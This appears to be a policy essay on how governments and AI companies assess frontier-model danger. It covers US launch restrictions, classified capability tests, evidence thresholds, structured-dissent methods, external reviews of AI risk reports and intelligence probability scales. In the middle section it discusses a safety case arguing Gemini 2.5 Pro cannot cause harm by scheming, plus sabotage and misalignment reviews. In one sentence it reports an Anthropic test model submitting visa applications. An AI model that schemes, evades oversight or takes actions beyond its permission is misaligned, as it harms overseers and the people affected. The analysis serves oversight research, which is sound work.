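Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with older models is correct. A scale like this would have given officials something to check before June 12. But that criterion is flawed because "existing tools" include last month's models. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, its jailbreaks could always score low while the total danger grows. Officials could reduce this problem by also comparing each model with a fixed one from, say, two years earlier. They should also be wary of leaving the scale to companies whose products it would restrict.

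### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

The government was gentler with OpenAI and acted before the launch. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, called it the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request followed conversations with the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI was to release the model first to a short list of trusted partners. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview.

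The fear was again about hacking, but it was less specific. No one appears to have reported a jailbreak, and the public reports describe only concern about how people could misuse a very capable model. It is unclear who assessed GPT-5.6 for the government, though CAISI may have tested it under its agreement with OpenAI. It is also unclear how long the assessors had, or what would have persuaded officials to widen access. So this decision can't be judged premature either.

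Deciding whether a particular hospital or bank should have a model is easier than deciding whether the model is safe for everybody, and officials can start with the most trustworthy customers while they learn more. Limiting a launch also causes less disruption than withdrawing a product that people have begun to rely on. But the government learns something from a preview only if somebody is collecting evidence from it, not if officials merely approve customers until they feel comfortable. The approvals would also give officials a lot of power over which businesses get the best tools, with no published standard for using it.

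### A classified threshold

The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was meant to provide a more regular procedure. It gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to create classified tests of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

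The order's "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within that limit. Thirty calendar days is slightly more than the 20 business days in the European code of practice, so testers who got the full period would be well placed by current standards, but the order doesn't guarantee it. The order also bars agencies from using this system as the basis for a compulsory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate power, to similar effect.

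Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from training a model to pass them and attackers from learning what to try. But it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly or applied it well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends giving the assessments to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and don't depend on AI developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision.

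This seems a good compromise, although the centres mostly work for the defence and security agencies whose judgement they would be checking. It would also take time, so the government would need to bring the centres in at the start of the 30 days, because a reviewer who arrives on day 28 can do little except agree.

### 120 days for the Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

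The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that it adopted its charter on October 15. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the 120 days began with the charter, which puts the deadline at about February 12, 2027. At its first meeting, the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and the control of AI models. Members did not discuss new laws or rules.

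This is more than six times as long as American agencies had for the Iraq estimate, but the subject is much broader and keeps changing. A report that tries to settle how dangerous today's models are could, like a slow laboratory trial, be out of date by the time it appears. The advisers would do better to recommend what evidence the government should collect and which findings should lead it to act.

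The task force's mandate may be a bigger problem than its deadline. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that Trump wants the task force to keep America ahead in AI, and that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal it would assess risks while preventing overregulation. These goals are legitimate, but a finding of serious danger would strengthen the case for regulation, so the people assessing the danger have a reason to prefer a milder finding. It would be safer to let the science advisers publish their conclusions about risk separately, before the task force decides how to respond.

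Part of the task force's work should continue past the deadline. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's member, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders have told companies they will not tolerate late reports. The first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A steady supply of such reports could help correct a conclusion the task force reaches too early in February, provided someone has the job of reopening it.

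No one has yet decided who will set the standards. Six AI companies signed an accord with Trump in September that commits them to independent safety evaluations and encourages them to develop standards together. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects the companies to form a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees American stockbrokers (*Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Council on Foreign Relations). He warns that nobody will trust the companies if they define safety, choose the measurements and pick the judges. He suggests that a national laboratory or a similar centre should help decide what to measure.

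### A report with no launch to approve

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reviews the research on general-purpose AI without recommending policies, so its contributors never have to declare a model safe or dangerous. Governments started the series after a 2023 summit in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and more than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated people to its advisory panel.

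This lets them leave disagreements unresolved. Experts differ widely, for example, on how likely people are to lose control of AI systems, and the report describes that range of opinion instead of choosing one answer. It also identifies gaps in the evidence about each risk, and no product launch depends on filling them quickly.

The report mostly expresses doubt in ordinary words rather than on the fixed probability scales that some official bodies use. A phrase such as "some experts" is vague in the same way as "most agencies" in the Iraq estimate, because it could mean three specialists or half the field. A record of disagreement is more useful if it includes who disagrees and what evidence would change their minds.

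A careful review also takes time. Work on the first full report ended on December 5, 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced striking results from a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them before publication in January. Shorter updates began in October 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up. Even so, Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview about two months after the 2026 report came out. An official who checked the report for information on Fable 5 on June 12 would have found nothing on that model or its predecessor.

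If a yearly report's writers stop collecting evidence two months before publication, the newest evidence in the current edition is between two and 14 months old, or eight months on average. If a developer releases a model every two months, a typical reader is about four models behind. The delay matters less for findings that change slowly, such as the weaknesses of a whole type of safeguard. The report is a good place to learn what kinds of evidence to trust, but it can't replace tests of a particular model.

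### How much evidence should a government wait for?

A government can also fail by asking for more evidence indefinitely. While it waits, the model stays on sale and the public bears the risk. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is essential to good policy, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are hard to measure or have never happened before will always have less evidence. AI companies also control much of the relevant information and can choose what to share.

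The three researchers point to tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. These comparisons are useful but don't settle the matter for AI. Historians pick out tobacco and fossil fuels because the danger was real, but in other cases, such as Iraq, a government acted on a danger that didn't exist.

How much proof to ask for depends on what each mistake would cost. In the worked example of a developer choosing between release and delay, the cut-off was 5/105. In general, if a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, restricting the model is the better choice when the probability of danger, *p*, satisfies:

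p > F / (F + M)

A government that insists on being 95% sure a model is dangerous before restricting it is behaving as if *F* were 19 times *M*, because 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95. That may be sensible for a model that is occasionally rude, but for one that might help someone start an epidemic, it would mean treating the restriction of a harmless model as 19 times worse than the release of a dangerous one. A government that restricts models whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1% is treating a miss as 99 times worse than a false alarm, and it should also be able to explain why.

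People who want more evidence before regulation reply that hasty rules also do harm. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argues that compulsory testing would slow American developers while foreign rivals carried on, and could help large companies keep out open-source competitors. A bad rule can also last for years, because the officials who wrote it and the companies that adapted to it both have reasons to keep it. The June order is a small example of the harm. On very short notice, it cut off all users of two models, including people using one of them to repair software.

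Casper and colleagues offer a good partial answer, arguing that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including registering models, requiring outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Such rules are much less burdensome than a ban, and the evidence they produce can support either stricter regulation or none. These rules would have helped in June, when officials seem to have lacked a simple comparison between Fable 5 and the models already on sale.

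Reporting rules are a weaker answer when a danger is urgent, because they don't stop an attack. A government can also keep collecting reports to avoid making a decision. If it has to restrict a model before it has good evidence, it could make the restriction expire after 30 days unless officials can justify renewing it. Officials would then have to keep investigating, and a mistaken order would do less damage. But the expiry date would also be a deadline, and if officials let the order lapse only because they had run out of time, they could miss a real danger.

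## Structured dissent and what it achieves

An expiry date makes officials look at a restriction again, but they may renew it unless somebody argues that it was a mistake. *Structured dissent* is a procedure that requires someone to argue against the leading conclusion or to review it independently. Israel and the United States turned to it after their intelligence failures, and AI companies have begun to invite outside critics. In experiments, people who really disagree improve a group's thinking more than people told to disagree.

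### Five procedures

A *devil's advocate* looks for the weakest assumptions behind an existing conclusion and presents the best case against it. The group then revises the conclusion or keeps it. In a variant called dialectical inquiry, the critic also has to propose a complete alternative based on the opposite assumptions.

*Competing teams* start from the evidence instead. Two groups receive the same information, work separately and defend their conclusions to the decision-maker. This takes more effort, and it is useful only if the teams would approach the evidence differently.

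The psychologist Gary Klein devised the *pre-mortem*. Before a plan goes ahead, its leader asks the team to imagine that the plan has already failed badly. Each member spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, then the team reads them out and uses them to strengthen the plan. Members can point out flaws without looking disloyal because everyone has been asked to explain the failure.

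In an *independent external review*, people outside the organisation examine the conclusion and its evidence, then report under their own names.

*Analysis of competing hypotheses* is the most elaborate method. Richards Heuer developed it at the CIA to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite explanation. Analysts list every reasonable explanation and every important piece of evidence, then mark whether each piece is consistent with each explanation. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour.

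### One failed test, three explanations

Suppose a new model fails a long biology task, and assessors want to know whether it lacks the ability. All the results in this matrix are invented.

| Result | It lacks the ability | It ran out of time | It declined for safety reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails nine of ten attempts | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Most failed attempts are still in progress at the time limit | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
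| A version without the usual refusals also fails | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| With four times as long, it succeeds in seven of ten attempts | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Number of inconsistent results | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The nine failures fit all three explanations, so they can't help to choose between them, even though they look like good evidence that the model lacks the ability. Without the last result, the first two explanations would be tied. The longer run is therefore the test worth waiting for, and an assessor who stopped after the first three results might have ruled out a real danger.

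The method has weaknesses even in theory. It counts a slight inconsistency the same as a fatal one, and it ignores how likely each explanation was to begin with. Two of the three results against the refusal explanation also overlap, because the unfinished attempts and the later successes both show that the model was willing to do the task. Counting them separately exaggerates the case against that explanation. Bayes' rule can correct all of these problems, but only if the assessors can put numbers on their judgements.

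### What the experiments found

Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory experiments on devil's advocates in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990). Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that received expert advice without criticism of it. Schwenk found no reliable advantage for dialectical inquiry over the same advice. The comparison was a weak test of devil's advocacy, because it shows only that some criticism is better than none.

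*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members had already chosen the same option, while in others one member preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers then recorded what further information the groups asked for. People usually ask for material that supports their choice, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Real disagreement worked partly by making the groups less confident.

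Dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In 2006, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hiring problem that they could solve only by sharing what each member alone knew. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began with a disagreement did significantly better, even when no member had started with the right answer.

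In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the advocates did, including one who was known to believe the position they had to argue. People apparently respond to someone's willingness to disagree in earnest, which assigning the role removes.

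Analysis of competing hypotheses has done worse. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or to work as they liked. Those who used it did not follow all its steps. The study found mixed evidence on whether the method reduced the tendency to favour one hypothesis, and some evidence that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate. Martha Whitesmith's experiment, also published in 2019, found that the method had no significant effect on the tendency to favour one hypothesis or on the influence of the order in which analysts received information. The second result matters here because people seize on a first answer by giving too much weight to early evidence.

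In *Coherence of Probability Judgments from Uncertain Evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people more realistic evidence, from sources of varying reliability. The method again brought no advantage, and its users gave weight to evidence that did not distinguish between the hypotheses, which is the mistake the matrix is meant to prevent. The matrix may still help assessors show colleagues how they reached a conclusion, but a completed matrix is poor evidence that the conclusion is right.

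The pre-mortem has had fewer trials. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic, and those who did a pre-mortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who simply criticised it or listed its pros and cons. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and this could not be tested because nobody carried out the plan.

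A newer option is to have an AI model play devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, studied groups that received a recommendation from one AI system. When a language model argued against the recommendation, the groups showed signs of judging better when to follow it. A language model can keep objecting without fatigue or social risk, but it can't be sincere in the way Nemeth's dissenters were.

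### How an objection can strengthen the view it attacks

Nemeth and other colleagues found a worse problem in a companion experiment, also from 2001. People who heard a devil's advocate spent more of their thinking on arguments for what they already believed. They seem to have treated the criticism as an exercise in defending their position.

A group can also take too much comfort from surviving an attack. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that a conclusion is wrong. An appointed critic argues against it, and the group rejects the criticism 90% of the time when the conclusion is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. After the group has rejected the criticism, the chance that the conclusion is wrong is:

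(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.16 / 0.88 ≈ 18%

These numbers are invented. A group in this position has learned almost nothing, yet it can now tell its superiors that the conclusion withstood a challenge.

Even a sincere dissenter's objections can become routine. George Ball, a senior State Department official, opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues came to treat him as the resident devil's advocate. They invited him to speak, felt that they had heard the other side and carried on. Once people expect someone to object, they can no longer infer from an objection that anything is unusual about the decision at hand.

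### Team B and the law of 2004

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let three teams of outsiders use the agency's secret information to write their own assessments of Soviet forces. Critics had complained that the official estimates were too optimistic. The best-known team, under the historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims, and the organisers deliberately chose members who took a gloomier view than the agencies did.

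The members of Pipes's team were sincere and had good access, but they were looking for one particular answer. Anne Hessing Cahn, who studied the declassified reports, found that the team expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The actual number was less than half that. The team also found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a new kind of submarine detector, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. Analysts of Iraq's weapons later reasoned in much the same way.

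Pipes's defenders reply that the agencies had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. This was a fair criticism, and a competing team was a good way to make it. But when everyone on a team holds the same view, the choice of members determines in advance whether the team will disagree with the official estimate. It would have been better to add a team of optimists, or to ask both sides beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

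After the intelligence failure over Iraq, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which required the new director of national intelligence to ensure that agencies conduct alternative analysis, also called red-team analysis, "as appropriate". This wording lets agencies decide when they need such analysis, and an agency that feels sure of its answer is the least likely to think it does. Artner, Girven and Bruce reported for RAND in 2016 that the agencies had made little effort to measure whether such techniques worked. In the small sample they reviewed, papers that used the techniques covered a wider range of outcomes, but it is unknown whether those papers were more often right.

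### Israel's devil's advocate in 2023

The office that Aman set up after the 1973 war had several advantages over an ordinary devil's advocate. According to Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of Aman's research division, its officers were experienced and unconventional, and they could send their papers directly to Aman's director and the country's main decision makers. In 1973 five of Aman's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria had no such way to reach the cabinet.

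In the weeks before Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023, the head of the office warned senior officers several times that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to Israeli press reports. This contradicted the accepted view that Hamas did not want a war. The warnings do not seem to have described an invasion on the scale of October 7, and Aman did not change its estimate.

Other dissent in the same organisation was just as sincere and more specific. The New York Times reported that Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for such an invasion more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst in the signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised the analyst's work but thought the scenario was imaginary.

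The office's performance is hard to judge without knowing how often it had given similar warnings that were not followed by war. If it warned of war every few months, as its job almost required, officers had some reason to discount it. But even without believing the warning, they could have put more troops on the border for a few weeks, and the procedure did not require them to explain why they had not.

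### Six reviewers and a safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. It published the argument as a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument had two main steps:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
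- Tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

If both steps of DeepMind's safety case are right, its conclusion follows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes how six outside reviewers looked for reasons to doubt those steps. Each reviewer read the case alone before the group discussed it, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. They acted as devil's advocates, trying to show that the system was not safe.

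They first looked for counter-examples to the claim DeepMind had used to support its first step, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In two cases, faulty software had caused such harm without anyone needing stealth. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

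The second example is weaker than the first because the reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion or many casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than half that amount. Both cases were also accidents, while DeepMind was concerned with deliberate harm. Still, DeepMind had said that such harm could not happen under ordinary oversight, and one good counter-example is enough to refute that.

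The reviewers then wrote three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that part of a safety case fails. They argued that a few tests cannot establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that DeepMind relied on human oversight without specifying what that oversight involved, and that testing a finished product is not enough without evidence about how the company works. They judged that the stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim DeepMind needed, which was that the model lacked the ability in real use.

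This criticism was more useful than a general complaint about uncertainty because it identified the step that needed better evidence. But the review probably had little chance to affect a release. It is dated April 2026, ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make any decision. They had little contact with the company beyond one clarification at the start and its comments on a draft. They wrote that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing.

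The work took each of the six about one day a week for three months, or roughly 13 working days. A full-time team might therefore finish a similar review within the 20 business days that the European code of practice suggests for testing, if it had the documents on the first day.

### Testing the person who decides

A good review achieves little if the executive who receives it does not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, address this problem in a later proposal, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They worry that time pressure and AI-written documents could produce a convincing safety case that nobody involved really understands.

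Under this proposal, the executive making the decision would sign a statement that they understand enough to make it, supported by tests of their ability to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The tests would cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the choice of how to frame it. The statement would also list what the executive does not understand and say whether it matters. Unease would count as a clue to an objection not yet put into words. OpenAI's testers felt such unease about the GPT-4o update, but the company had no procedure for using it.

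A pre-mortem would be a good way to test whether an executive can challenge a decision. The examiner could ask the executive to imagine that the model caused a disaster six months after release and to explain how it happened. An executive who can only repeat the summary would struggle to answer.

The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company and devised suitable tests, but nobody has taken them yet. It is also unclear who would be willing to fail a chief executive. The board would be the obvious choice, but its members would need to pass the test first.

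### Who picks the reviewers, and who can stop them

AI companies usually choose their own critics. Under Anthropic's policy, the company selects external reviewers in consultation with its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must approve them. The Trust gained this power in April 2026, along with the right to demand a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They see everything in the risk report except what the law requires the company to withhold, and they can publish whatever they like except confidential information.

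The weak point is timing, because reviewers' criticism can arrive more than five weeks after executives approve a risk report. Reviewers can receive the report up to a week after the board does, and they then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report.

The terms of METR's work with Anthropic have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since given six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot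 veto their conclusions.

METR had the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic for eleven weeks to study how fast the company's research was accelerating, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on evidence that Anthropic had redacted.

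OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which is to have six people at the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised.

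| Review | Who chose the reviewers | What they could see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case | The reviewers themselves | Published documents | DeepMind could comment on a draft |
| Anthropic's misalignment risk (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Anthropic | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| Anthropic's research speed (METR) | Anthropic | Internal data and staff | Anthropic could redact, and METR could say so |
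| Apollo's work at OpenAI (Mowshowitz) | OpenAI | Selected models, data, records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some staff remarks |

The reviewers with the most freedom had the least access, while those inside the companies saw far more but could show the public little of it. The rule on staff conversations could be a particularly serious limitation. The CIA analyst's admission about wanting to prove something was among the most revealing evidence in the Iraq inquiry, but a reviewer at OpenAI could not publish a remark like that based on the conversation alone.

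Outside reviewers with access to private documents can find things that other outsiders cannot. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public learned that this doubt was missing from the public version only because an outsider had read both.

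Private exchanges can also improve an assessment before publication. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers followed up on arguments in Anthropic's drafts and obtained further evidence, which led to changes in both the company's report and the review. For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

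Critics doubt that such reviewers are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR is funded by donations, so it has one less reason to please the companies, but it still needs their cooperation. Its criticism of Anthropic's survey and its calculation of the 1.97 figure show that it is willing to embarrass the company, but readers can't tell from these examples whether it has softened other criticisms.

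Other people distrust evaluators for nearly the opposite reason. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of them for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. If all the reviewers share a worldview, they could repeat Team B's mistake. More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Some signatories work for evaluators that would gain from this proposal, but it is still the best answer to both complaints.

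Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that even good reviewers cannot simply audit these risks, because there are no settled methods for measuring them. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that many people can argue about it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) replies, in effect, that some of this evidence would help criminals or competitors. That objection is more convincing for details about weapons than for figures on how fast a company's research is speeding up, which the public needs to judge the company's claims.

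### Protecting staff who object

Employees have access that outside reviewers lack, but they risk more by speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

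California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars large AI developers from punishing employees who handle safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no other law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about the investigation.

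The law would be less help to someone who felt only a vague unease, as OpenAI's GPT-4o testers did. It also covers only some employees and very large harms. A company's own rules can go further. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously to more than one person, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promises to protect them from retaliation. The company also shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can notice if the public version is misleading.

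Evaluators need protection too. The Forum's letter asks companies not to sue evaluators over unflattering findings and calls for funding that would continue after such findings. Without these protections, a reviewer who depends on being invited back has much the same reason to stay quiet as an employee who wants a promotion.

### What an objection needs

The experiments support using critics who sincerely doubt the conclusion, so the executive who wants the launch should not choose the critics. The board could ask staff privately who disagrees and invite the best informed dissenters to make the case, alongside an outside reviewer with a different background.

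The critics also need to see the evidence while it can still change the decision. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Early criticism should also get a fairer hearing, because the Israeli scouts turned against dissenters mainly when their deadline was close.

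Sincere reviewers with access and time are still not enough if the person in charge can ignore their objections. The State and Energy departments put their doubts about Iraq's aluminium tubes in the 2002 estimate, and nobody had to rebut them. Anthropic asks reviewers to list their disagreements, but its policy does not commit the company to reply, and none of the Forum's five conditions requires a reply either. A simple rule would be that nobody can approve a launch without answering in writing every objection that would change the decision if correct. Each answer would have to cite evidence or name a test that could settle the matter.

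There appears to be no experiment on such a duty, and it could itself become a formality, with lawyers drafting polite dismissals. Limiting it to objections that could change the decision would keep the number manageable. The duty should not give critics a veto, because people are more hostile to a dissenter who can stop them from finishing. An executive without a good answer could still go ahead, but the board would see the objection and the lack of a good answer before the launch.

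## Explicit confidence ratings and what they improve

Even in a written answer to an objection, an executive can call a risk "low", and the critic and the board may interpret the word differently. Such differences can be large. In March 1951, American intelligence officers wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked one of the officers, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

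Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest were in between. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that this shook him perhaps more than the chairman's misreading did. A gap between 20% and 80% is a good reason to go back over the evidence, but because the wording was vague, the board finished without noticing that its members disagreed about the danger.

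Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give such words fixed meanings. They started with 11 phrases but cut the list to five because they decided their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned putting adjectives such as "serious" in front of it.

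Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully he wrote. Kent admitted they were right about the readers and said he deplored it. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and its near equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

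### The American and British scales

Kent's scale never became standard, but the US and the UK now each have an official one. The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

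| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
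| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The scales differ most in the middle. An American analyst who thinks an event has a 42% chance must call it "unlikely", while a British analyst should call it a "realistic possibility". A minister would probably react differently to those two phrases, so Kent's problem could recur whenever the two countries share an assessment.

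The UK government prefers words because a figure such as 55% would look too precise for a judgement that isn't based on quantitative data. This is reasonable, but a reader without the table sees only the word.

Both countries also ask analysts to state how well supported a judgement is. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. American analysts must explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would change it. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

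### How "highly likely" became "will"

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, uses the yardstick in its assessments of AI. The newest, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028, as does the NCSC's annual review of November 3, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports the review's most prominent judgement, that attackers are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. On the yardstick, that means a chance of about 80 to 90%.

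The yardstick can also correct a reader's first impression. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the review's chapter on AI, the NCSC judges that AI is "unlikely" to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors. Many people would take this as a polite way of saying no, but on the yardstick "unlikely" means a 25 to 35% chance.

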